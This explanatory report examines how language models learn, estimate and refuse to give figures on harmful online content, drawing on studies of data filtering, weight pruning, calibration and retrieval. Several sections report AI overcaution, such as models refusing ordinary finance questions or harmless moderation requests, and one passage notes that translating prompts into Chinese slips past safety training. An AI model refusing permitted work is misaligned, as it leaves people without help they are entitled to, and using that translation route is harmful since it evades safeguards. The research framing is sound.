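The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, it would take about one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train the filtered model. When they removed whole documents instead, it would take about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, at least up to that size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but they kept their knowledge of the humanities and other sciences, and were only slightly worse at biology.

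Many of the models' written answers were repetitive nonsense, including one that called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". Others were fluent but false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. So a model without the facts about a subject won't necessarily indicate that it lacks them.

Filtering weakened models' ability to recognize medical text less than it weakened their medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to separate medical tokens from others and found that the probes were only slightly less accurate on filtered models, with a smaller gap in larger models. But the filtered models were much weaker at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think these models can detect that a text is unfamiliar, which is enough to identify it as medical but not to identify the branch of medicine.

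This would also explain why removing toxic text harms recognition more. An insult mostly consists of ordinary words that are common in harmless sentences, so it doesn't look unfamiliar to the model. To recognise it, the model has to learn from examples how people use those words to abuse someone.

How a developer filters training data may also affect refusals. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered general questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

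### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason filtering worked on biology but has had mixed results with toxicity. They distinguish knowledge, meaning precise facts that come from a small set of documents, from propensities, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request. If a developer removes the few documents that contain a fact, the model has nowhere else to learn it. A propensity doesn't depend on exact information, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

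General training data won't teach a model which mutation researchers observed in a particular virus. But a model that has never trained on a racist post can still write one, because its training data includes the names of ethnic groups and angry arguments about football and politics, which it can combine.

Several results fit this idea. As the previous section described, a small model that Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than one trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from that study and found that filtering did not consistently make the models' safety training harder to undo.

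Image generators show a similar pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes models trained without any images that a safety filter had judged unsafe. In tests, they still produced unsafe images, at a rate of 9.6% in one setup and 23.1% in another that used real rather than synthetic images. Further training on a small collection of safe, attractive pictures raised the rate, perhaps because the models got better at producing realistic images in general.

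O'Brien and colleagues present this hypothesis as speculation. It rests on comparisons between studies that used different models, filters and tests, and nobody has yet removed a body of facts and a propensity from the same model in the same way. Filtering also seems to weaken a propensity without removing it. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models produced less toxic text, and the clean model in Li and colleagues' experiment was less toxic than the others until the team tried to correct them.

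Many kinds of harmful content draw on both a willingness to do harm and specific facts. A convincing fraud script needs a willingness to deceive, which a model could learn from any crime novel, and accurate details of how a particular bank contacts its customers. Filtering might remove those details, so the model would write vaguer scams. Extremist propaganda depends less on precise facts, so filtering would probably do less to prevent it.

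*Alignment Pretraining* suggests one response for writing about AI that misbehaves: developers could add explanations to some of it, include more examples of good behaviour, and remove only the most harmful material. The equivalent for hate speech would be to keep plenty of discussion and some examples, and use post-training to deal with the model's behaviour.

### Disabling generation in a finished model

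A developer can also try to remove an ability after training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this on three open models released in 2024: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and two versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion and 32 billion.

They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but do little else. To find them, they gave each weight *W* a score based on a set of harmful requests and answers:

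score = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting the harmful answer, so a low *L* means that the model is likely to write that answer. The second term is the rate at which *L* changes as *W* changes. Together, the two terms estimate how *L* would change if the researchers set the weight to zero. A strongly negative score means that *L* would rise, making the harmful answer less likely. The researchers ranked the weights by this score, kept any that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest of the top group to zero.

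That group made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights out of 8 billion. When the team disabled the same number of similar weights chosen at random, almost nothing changed. The weights also weren't specific to one kind of harm. Disabling those found using malware requests greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence.

The table gives results for two of the models. For the first four rows, the researchers kept the models from refusing, because a refusal would have left nothing to score.

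| | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals when asked to explain a harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
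| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

The models almost stopped generating harmful content, but they could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks fairly well. Further tests indicated that much of the knowledge behind the harmful answers was still in the weights. These results are the clearest experimental evidence that a model can understand a harm without being able to produce it.

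Llama did get worse at recognizing harm in one respect, wrongly calling 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The researchers had written these requests as counterparts to the harmful ones, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary text. Even so, a model with a false positive rate near that would be useless for measuring something as rare as hate speech.

The altered models also began refusing nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, unless the researchers kept them from refusing. Llama's refusal rate rose on ordinary questions about personal finance too, from 2.3% to 70.1%. The smaller Qwen model refused only 1.4% of these questions, but it began 73% of its replies with an apology. Orgad and colleagues think this happened because financial questions are close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as those about insider trading.

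The team then tried to separate factual knowledge in the same way. They found the weights that contributed most to each model's answers to 1,000 trivia questions and disabled those weights. In all three models, factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in proportion. Unlike harmful generation, factual recall seems to depend on parts of the model that many other abilities share. The experiment covered only general trivia, and a narrower set of facts might be easier to isolate.

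The researchers could remove recognition from the smaller Qwen model without much other damage, but every attempt to remove it from Llama also harmed Llama's factual knowledge and general fluency.

Post-training may create the separation between generation and other abilities. The team could cut harmful output by 92% in the post-trained version of Llama while losing no more than five percentage points on trivia. With the same limit on lost trivia performance, they could cut it by 48% in the version that had only been pre-trained. The separation was also clearer in larger models, which may be encouraging for today's much larger ones, but nobody has published the same experiment on a leading assistant.

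### What happens to a prevalence figure

The experiments affected the three abilities in different ways.

| | Knowledge | Recognition | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out toxic text (Longpre and colleagues, Li and colleagues) | Hardly tested | Worse | Less toxic, but far from harmless |
| Filtering out a technical subject (O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford) | Mostly gone | Good for the whole subject, poor for its branches | Few correct answers without outside help |
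| Disabling weights (Orgad and colleagues) | Mostly intact | Mostly intact, with more false alarms | Nearly gone |

A prevalence figure is a piece of knowledge. Facebook, for example, published a precise 2020 figure for hate speech in a company post, and news stories repeated it. A model should still be able to learn that figure if a developer removes every hateful post from the training data but keeps the reporting.

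The same reasoning shows how a developer could lose this knowledge. A hate speech filter that worked like O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter would almost certainly remove Facebook's announcement and most other reporting on the subject. The model could probably still write an insult, since that is a propensity rather than knowledge, but it would lack information about how common insults are. A badly aimed filter can therefore remove the useful knowledge more thoroughly than the harmful behaviour, so the false positives on reporting pages, described in the previous section, are more serious than their small share of the data suggests.

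Filtering single tokens could help or hurt a model's knowledge of how common harmful content is, depending on what the classifier marks. If it marked only abusive language, it could hide a slur that a journalist had quoted and leave the statistics in the next paragraph. If it marked the whole subject, as Rathi and Radford's did with medicine, it might hide the words "hate speech" and leave the figure of 10 in every 10,000 views without showing the model what was counted.

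Some figures would get through even a fairly strict filter. Rathi and Radford point out that a model can learn from short passages in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A widely quoted statistic might similarly get past the filter in an article about advertising or a company's share price.

A model that is worse at recognizing harmful content could still repeat a published figure for how common it is. But platforms such as Pinterest use language models to label the samples behind these figures. If the developer of such a model had filtered nearly all toxic text out of its training data, the model might mislabel more posts, and the platform would publish a less accurate figure for other models to learn.

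All of this is inference from experiments on toxicity, biology and medicine. No published study appears to have asked both a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model how common harmful content is. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so anyone can test them, but their filter removed biology text, so the results would tell us little about hate speech statistics.

A direct test would need at least three models: one trained on unfiltered text, one trained without hateful posts, and one trained without any text that mentions hate speech. Researchers could ask all three for published figures, including some that appear on thousands of pages in the training data and some that appear on only a few. If the inference is right, the first two models should do about equally well, and the third should do worse, especially on the rarer figures. They should then repeat the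 questions with the relevant report in the prompt. If the third model then answered correctly, it would have lacked only the fact. If it still gave no answer, either the filter would have damaged its ability to read about the subject, or later training would have trained it to refuse.

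## How accurate and calibrated models' estimates are

A model can get a number wrong even if its developer filtered nothing relevant out of the training data. If a user asks what share of tweets are hateful, the model can reach an answer in three ways, each with its own typical errors.

| How the model gets its number | Example | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a published figure | It repeats the 0.29% that researchers found for one day in 2022 | It never learned the figure, or it attaches the figure to the wrong year, place or definition |
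| Estimating from related knowledge | It reasons that most tweets are about everyday subjects and suggests less than 1% | The estimate leans towards whatever people write about most, and the range is too narrow |
| Retrieving a source | It finds the study and quotes it | It picks a poor source or misreads a good one |

The user often can't tell which of these happened, because "about 0.3% of tweets" looks the same in each case.

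### Recalling a published figure

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues found in *NaijaFacts* (2026) that models recall official statistics much better for some countries than for others. They wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as fertility rates, and asked eight models to answer them for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) answered 66% to 79% of the British and American questions correctly. None of them answered more than 31% of the Nigerian questions correctly in any language.

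The weakness was mostly with numbers. On a larger set of questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 got 98% right on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. So a model that can describe a terrorist group's history in detail may still lack reliable figures about what the group has done.

Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the format of the statistics causes the models' errors. All the figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training data consist mostly of ordinary prose. The team did not test this explanation. If it is right, a model should easily learn Facebook's 2020 figure for hate speech, which news stories repeated in full sentences, but probably not a regional figure from one row of Childlight's technical note.

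This test required the models to give only the answer and counted a refusal as wrong. The scores therefore measure how often the models knew a figure, but not how often they would mislead a user who let them express doubt.

Perfect recall is no guarantee either, as the 485,000 reports of "AI-generated" abuse material showed.

### How to score a range

A model that can't recall a figure can still give a range. To test its calibration, researchers ask it many questions with known answers and request a 90% interval for each, meaning a range the model is 90% sure contains the answer. The share of intervals that contain the answer is called coverage, and it should be about 90% if the model is well calibrated.

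Twenty questions are too few to judge a model's calibration reliably. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% confident in each answer would get sixteen or fewer right about 13% of the time by chance, so serious tests use hundreds of questions.

Coverage is also easy to cheat. A model could answer "between 0 and 100%" eighteen times and give two absurd ranges, and its coverage would be perfect. The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a 90% interval, the formula is:

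score = width + (2 / 0.1) × distance by which the interval misses the truth

Lower scores are better. The 0.1 is the 10% chance of a miss that a 90% interval allows, so each percentage point of error costs as much as 20 points of width. Here are some possible answers to the question about hateful tweets, taking 0.29% as the truth:

| Interval | Width | Misses by | Score | Score using logarithms |
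|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1% to 5% | 4 | 0.71 | 4 + 14.2 = 18.2 | 26.4 |
| 0.01% to 100% | 99.99 | 0 | 100.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.001% to 0.003% | 0.002 | 0.287 | 5.7 | 92.5 |

The factor of 20 rewards a model for reporting its honest 90% interval. Raising the top of the range by a tiny amount adds that amount to the penalty for width, but reduces the penalty for missing by 20 times as much if the truth lies above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty whenever the model's probability that the truth is higher is above 5%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

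The basic score is flawed when the true figure is close to zero, because it barely penalizes underestimates. A guess here can't be more than 0.29 percentage points too low. The last range in the table is about a hundred times too low, but it scores better than the range of 1% to 5%, whose lower end is only about three times too high.

If every number is converted to its logarithm before scoring, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) scores intervals this way, mainly to stop questions with huge answers from dominating the average. Scoring on logarithms is the better choice for harmful content, where a realistic answer may be 0.3% or 0.003%.

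### How good the estimates are

Researchers need unpublished statistics to test estimation separately from recall. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) created some for *OPENESTIMATE* by filtering large datasets with random conditions. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The benchmark has 178 statistics on jobs and salaries, company finance, and health. For each one, a model had to give a probability distribution, which shows both its best guess and how unsure it is.

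The researchers compared each guess with an estimate based on a few randomly chosen records from the same dataset. Overall, a model's guess was about as accurate as an estimate from five records. The table shows how often guesses from OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the better models, were closer to the truth than the estimates from records.

| Subject | Closer than 5 data points | Closer than 30 data points |
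|---|---|---|
| Jobs and salaries | 37% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 38% |

The guesses were more useful when combined with data. Adding o4-mini's guess to five data points gave a better estimate than the data alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

The models were poorly calibrated. The true value should fall in each quarter of a distribution 25% of the time, but for every type of model it fell in the lowest quarter too often, so the models tended to overestimate. Their confidence was a reasonable guide to their accuracy in health, but not reliably in the other two subjects. Changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

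Five people give a rough idea of average weight, but five random tweets would include no hateful ones more than 98% of the time. Even an estimate that hateful tweets are under 1% of the total would be far more informative than that sample, so it would be wrong to conclude that a model's estimate of hate speech is also worth five data points. For rare content, it is more useful to compare a model's estimate with the thousands of posts that a proper prevalence study needs.

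The models in this test are now well behind the leading ones, and they could not search the web. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) also tested older and mostly small models, using questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the truth only 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly changed how often the intervals contained the truth. GPT-4o-mini's did so 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% intervals and 64% when they asked for 99%.

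The team corrected this from outside the model by measuring how far the intervals missed on questions with known answers, then widening later intervals enough to reach the requested coverage. The method works only if the new questions resemble the old ones. Few figures on harmful content are well established, so a developer would struggle to find enough questions with known answers to make the correction.

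The newer *QuantSightBench* has 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and about a tenth of the questions concern crime and law. Qin and Andriushchenko let 11 models search about 320,000 earlier news articles and asked for intervals that would contain the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its intervals containing the true value. GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, and the lowest score was 61.5%.

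The models did worst on very large and very small numbers, which matter most for harmful content because counts of reports and removals often run into the millions and prevalence figures are usually tiny percentages. Most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but most fell below 65% for answers above 100,000. Several also had poor interval scores for answers between 0 and 1, which include many rates and percentages.

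Coverage also fell from 75% to 68% when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for a range without specifying a 90% confidence level. Most people who ask an assistant about hate speech won't specify a confidence level, so they will probably get the narrower ranges.

The leading companies have released several stronger models since this test. Newer models generally did better in it than older ones from the same company, so the shortfall may be smaller now. The questions were also about the future, which is harder to estimate than the amount of hate speech last year. But a forecaster can allow for a harder question by giving a wider range, and these models gave ranges that were too narrow.

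### Why estimates may lean towards the dramatic

A model has to estimate how common something is from what people have written, and people write more about some things than others. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), called the resulting gap between text and reality reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times, so a reader who knew the world only through this text might think that murder was more common than breathing.

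Their figures for transport accidents show the size of the effect.

| | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | About 7,300 |

The last column is only a rough comparison, since the text also covers other years and countries. Still, a plane crash got thousands of times as much attention as a car crash. Gordon and Van Durme explain that writers leave out what readers already know and choose subjects readers find interesting.

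In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Early language models repeated this bias, but larger ones partly overcome it. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the usual colours of 521 objects. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that appeared most often with the object was right 44% of the time. The largest models of the day were right more than 80% of the time after five examples. The researchers suggest that these models may make better use of words such as "most", which state directly what is typical.

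Naming the usual colour of a banana is much easier than estimating what percentage of bananas are green. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) found a similar limit in *Event knowledge in large language models*. The models they tested almost always rated a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, as more likely than an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was unusual, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Most questions about prevalence are of this second kind. Today's models are far more capable than those tested, but neither study measured whether a model can estimate numerically how rare something is.

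No published test appears to show whether reporting bias makes models' estimates of harmful content too high or too low, but the effect probably differs between harms. A single terrorist attack, like a plane crash, can fill newspapers for weeks. A model that judges how much terrorist propaganda is online by how much is written about it will probably guess too high.

Most fraud victims lose modest sums and nobody writes about them, so a model may underestimate how many people lose money to scams. The cases that do reach the news often involve someone's life savings, so the model may also overestimate the typical loss.

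News stories about child abuse tend to concern criminal networks, predatory strangers and, recently, AI-generated images. A model could therefore overestimate how common these are and underestimate more ordinary experiences, such as unwanted sexual messages from classmates.

Models probably overestimate how fast all three harms are growing, because "reports rise 8,400%" makes a better headline than "little change since last year". A model trained on many such headlines may report that a problem is getting worse even when it has no recent figure.

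Training-data filters could make the effect of reporting bias on a model's estimates worse. The most useful protection against that bias is text that states how common something is. If a filter removed the statistical reports on a harm but left news stories about individual cases, the model would have to estimate from the stories.

### The closest test involving crime

No published benchmark appears to test the figures models give for online abuse, fraud or extremism. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, come closest to testing estimates of a harm against recorded data. They asked seven models to rate, from 1 to 10, how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Los Angeles and Chicago, then compared the ratings with recorded violent crime.

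Every model's ratings matched the crime data moderately well. But in Los Angeles, all seven models rated neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents as less safe than their crime and income levels would predict. In Chicago, the researchers could not separate the influence of racial makeup from that of violence, because the neighbourhoods with the highest share of Black residents also tended to have the most recorded violence.

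Recorded crime depends partly on where the police patrol, so the researchers repeated the analysis with homicide, which is nearly always recorded. The pattern remained, and it was stronger in models that were better at telling a city's neighbourhoods apart, so knowing more about the city did not remove the stereotype.

Hiding the neighbourhood's name doesn't solve the problem, because most of the models gave ratings that barely varied when they had only map coordinates. Removing the name therefore removed the real information about crime along with the bias.

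These are safety ratings, not estimates of crime rates, and several of the models are small. But an assistant that guesses which groups post the most hate speech or commit the most fraud could make the same kind of mistake. It would do better to give a measured figure or say that it has none.

### Putting uncertainty into words

Assistants often use phrases such as "very unlikely" or "fairly certain" instead of numbers. An answer about prevalence may need one phrase for how common the content is and another for how good the evidence is. Current models seem much better at choosing the first phrase than the second.

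*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models 100 simulated sets of predictions about events such as floods. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and depended mainly on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers.

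GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty. No model exceeded 0.40 for certainty, though GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 when the researchers measured the spread of the predictions differently. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers were. Giving them the key statistics did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

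The same habit would hide how much answers about harmful content differ in reliability. The 0.29% figure for hateful tweets comes from a large random sample that people labelled by hand, while any percentage for terrorist propaganda is close to a guess. If an assistant calls both "somewhat uncertain", the user can't tell which to rely on.

Models also interpret phrases such as "unlikely" differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models share the general structure of people's probability language but do not match the numbers people attach to each phrase. Asking the models to explain their choices made each one more consistent but no closer to human usage. An assistant can avoid this problem by giving a numerical range.

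Developers might be able to train models to be better calibrated, but "calibrated" has several meanings. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to produce random numbers that follow a stated distribution. Typical errors fell by a factor of two to four, even for some kinds of distribution not used in training, though some models got worse at arithmetic.

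This is like training a model to imitate a fair die. A model could do that perfectly and still give a far too confident estimate of how common hate speech is on Facebook, and Baldelli and colleagues say they did not study confidence in facts. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest the more direct approach of using their interval score as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model would then get a higher reward for giving narrow ranges when it has good evidence and wide ranges when it does not.

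### Why a training cut-off matters more for trends

Slightly old figures are often good enough when a user asks how common some content is, because prevalence tends to change slowly relative to its level. They are much less useful when the user asks whether the content is increasing.

Meta's figures for violent content on Facebook, which rose by about a third between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, are a good example. Suppose a model's training data end in March 2026:

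| The user's question | The model's best answer | True answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common is it? | About 0.155% | About 0.205% | About a quarter too low |
| How much has it changed since the end of 2025? | No sign of a change | Up 0.05 percentage points | Misses the whole rise |

The missing 0.05 points are a fairly small part of the level but all of the trend.

Older figures also have more time to spread. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that text from George W. Bush's presidency would contain many statements that he was president, though he no longer was in 2013. Similarly, a model's training data probably contains Childlight's old estimate of 300 million child victims far more often than the revised figures in the 2026 index. Much of what people write about a given year appears only later, so training data will usually be thinnest for the last few months before the cut-off.

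A model can also report an unfounded trend by comparing figures based on different methods, such as Childlight's 2024 and 2026 estimates of online solicitation.

An assistant without search should therefore say what date its figures are from and be more cautious about trends than about levels. It could answer, "Meta estimated that violent content made up about 0.15% of views on Facebook at the end of 2025. I don't have a later figure, so I can't tell you whether it has risen since."

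### Looking the figure up

With retrieval, an assistant can find information published after the cut-off, but it still has to choose between sources that disagree. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested how 13 models do this. They first asked a model a question with a numerical answer. They then told it that a named news site had given a figure, anywhere from a third of the true value to three times it, and asked again. They repeated this nearly 670,000 times with 132 news sites of varying reliability and popularity.

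A sensible reader would change their answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. In matched comparisons, the models did so only 51% to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small.

When models revised a wrong first answer, they moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it. Larger and newer models were better at this part of the task. GPT-5, for instance, kept 92% of its correct answers when the researchers gave it a false figure. But these models were no better than the others at weighing a source's reliability.

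One cause is that the models do not fully use the information they have about sources. When asked to rate each site before answering, they gave ratings that matched expert assessments moderately well, and then gave reliable sites somewhat more weight. A developer could easily add a similar instruction to an assistant.

In most of the trials, the researchers told the models what a site had reported instead of having them search. Two smaller models did no better when the researchers presented the claim as a search result. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact scores are out of date. The weakness would be serious for statistics on AI-generated abuse material, since a popular news site can leave a headline figure uncorrected long after the clearinghouse has changed its own page.

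Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models used outside information best on subjects where their own answers were already accurate. Search may therefore help less with obscure figures than with well-known ones.

Once an assistant has found the right source, it must still get the right number from it. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) proposes a test of this with 30 requests for figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. More than half require a calculation, such as a difference or an average, and four depend on choosing the right concept. Each request names the dataset to use, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent can find the right source.

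No published test appears to check the number, date, definition and source that assistants with search give when asked how common harmful content is. Researchers could build one from existing material, including Meta's prevalence reports and the NCMEC breakdown. It should include pairs of figures that are easy to confuse, such as a share of views and a share of users.

Qin and Andriushchenko found that models generally gave better ranges for numerical forecasts when they could search the news than when they had only the question or a short background note. The gain was largest for the weaker open models and smaller for the strongest models. Coverage was about 86% when a model stopped after one round of searching and 65% when it went on to five, probably because models searched longest on the hardest questions.

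Qin and Andriushchenko note that most other forecasting benchmarks use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. A good score on those shows that a model can judge whether something will happen, but answering a prevalence question requires estimating how much of something there is.

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes because they eventually find out what happened, but the true prevalence of harmful content often never becomes known. For example, nobody will announce the true share of terrorist propaganda online, so nobody can score an assistant's estimate of it or train the assistant to make a better one.

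Even for hateful tweets, the true rate depends on the definition, which is partly why the two studies of the same day's tweets found 0.29% and 0.7%. If the user hasn't specified a definition, a range of 0.2% to 1% would be more honest than 0.25% to 0.35%, although the narrower range would score better with anyone who took 0.29% as the truth.

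## When assistants refuse questions about harm

An assistant can know a figure and still withhold it. Suppose it receives these two requests:

- "Write a post to recruit people to a neo-Nazi group."
- "How many neo-Nazi recruitment posts did Facebook remove last year?"

An assistant should decline to write a neo-Nazi recruitment post, but it should answer a question about removals of such posts. A model that has learned to avoid the subject will refuse both requests.

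### How a model learns to avoid a subject

Developers worry most about harmful requests, so their examples for refusal training may include far more of those than of harmless ones. These invented numbers show what can happen:

| Requests that mention neo-Nazi recruitment | In the training examples | From real users |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the assistant to write a recruitment post | 950 | 50 |
| Ask about recruitment posts | 50 | 950 |
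| How often "refuse everything on this subject" is right | 95% | 5% |

A model that refuses every request about harmful content does well in training, so training does little to teach it the difference between writing harmful posts and counting them. Refusing everything fails once the public uses the assistant, because most people who raise the subject are students, reporters or worried parents. Developers can correct this by adding harmless requests that use the same vocabulary to the training data.

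Guardrails also learn from examples, so they can go wrong in the same way. The guardrails described earlier flagged many harmless sentences about transgender people. Refusals can also spread to related subjects. For example, Llama began refusing ordinary questions about personal finance after researchers disabled some of its weights.

### What older models got wrong

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, a 2024 paper by Kristina Gligorić and colleagues, measured how often models confused talking about harmful language with using it. The team paired hateful posts with expert-written replies opposing them, and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines with replies correcting them. In one task, a model decided whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. In the other, it decided whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation, as a content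 filter would.

GPT-4 did best overall, but it still made many mistakes:

| GPT-4's results | Hate speech | Vaccine misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies it took to be using the harmful language | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Replies it labelled as hate speech or misinformation | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| The same, with a better prompt | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Harmful posts it caught | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| The same, with a better prompt | 77.6% | 89.6% |

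The better prompt explained the distinction, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave examples, and told the model to reason step by step. It removed most of the false alarms and reduced detection only slightly.

Some of the errors depended on which group the text was about. GPT-4 labelled 12.2% of the replies defending Jewish people as hate speech, but only 1.2% of those defending women. A classifier that reacts to mentions of a group could also block a question about prevalence, such as "How common is antisemitism on Facebook?", even though the question quotes no abuse.

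GPT-4 is now several generations old. The models were also labelling texts rather than answering users, so the study is better evidence about guardrails and data filters than about refusals.

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models abusive posts with the instruction to "detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning", a request a moderator might reasonably make. They counted a reply as a false refusal if the model declined or added unrequested moral advice. On three collections of English posts, the false refusal rate ranged from 2.7% for one version of Qwen to 32.5% for Mixtral, and larger models did not consistently do better.

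The researchers then checked whether some subjects triggered more refusals than others. For each one, they calculated a bias ratio:

bias ratio = share of the refused posts that concern the subject / share of all posts that concern it

On average, the models refused posts about nationality, religion and political ideology more often than posts in general (ratios of 1.63, 1.49 and 1.36, where 1 means about equally often), and posts about gender and sex less often (0.81). Refused posts were generally more toxic than the rest, while swear words made less difference.

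Im and colleagues also avoided most refusals by translating the English posts into Chinese, having GPT-4o mini clean them up, and translating the results back. On one collection, false refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. However, they think models refuse less in Chinese because their safety training is weaker in that language. The same method would therefore probably get harmful requests past the model too, which makes it a poor fix for an assistant that anyone can use.

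Cleaning up a hateful post is a harder case for a model than saying how common harmful content is, because the prompt contains the abuse. Most of the nine models were also small or already old when the paper appeared. Neither study is enough to determine how a current assistant handles a request for a statistic.

### How much of the problem remains

The best recent figures are in an appendix to a study of persuasion, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). In August 2026, Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. Several of these sets contain only harmless requests that look harmful. The best known, XSTest (2023), includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

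| Set of harmless requests | Lowest refusal rate of the six models | Highest | Opus 5 requests blocked by a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| OKTest | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| PHTest | 1.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2% | 32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 15.2% | 45.2% | 13.0% |

The models now refuse almost none of the harmless requests in the older test sets, which only superficially resemble harmful ones. They still refuse many requests in OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, which are harder to tell apart from harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, had the highest refusal rate on both, so an assistant that runs on such a model may refuse far more than one that runs on the company's best model.

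The last column counts requests that Anthropic's guardrail stopped before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, these made up nearly three-quarters of all blocked or declined requests, and counting only the refusals that Opus 5 wrote would miss them. Opus 5 was the only one of the six models with many such blocks.

Repeating a refused request seldom gets an answer. Jordan repeated the harmless or merely controversial requests that each model had refused. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15% of them got a mixture of refusals and answers. Most of the rest got the same kind of response every time.

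Changing what the request asks for helps much more. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to provide something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. The rewritten requests asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. In 263 cases, the model didn't refuse the new version on any of four attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 cases would have had no refusals. A guardrail caused one of the two failures.

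This is the most encouraging evidence for questions about prevalence, since a number gives the user even less to act on than an explanation does. But the experiment used only requests that the models already answered some of the time. Rewording might not work as well for subjects that a model always refuses.

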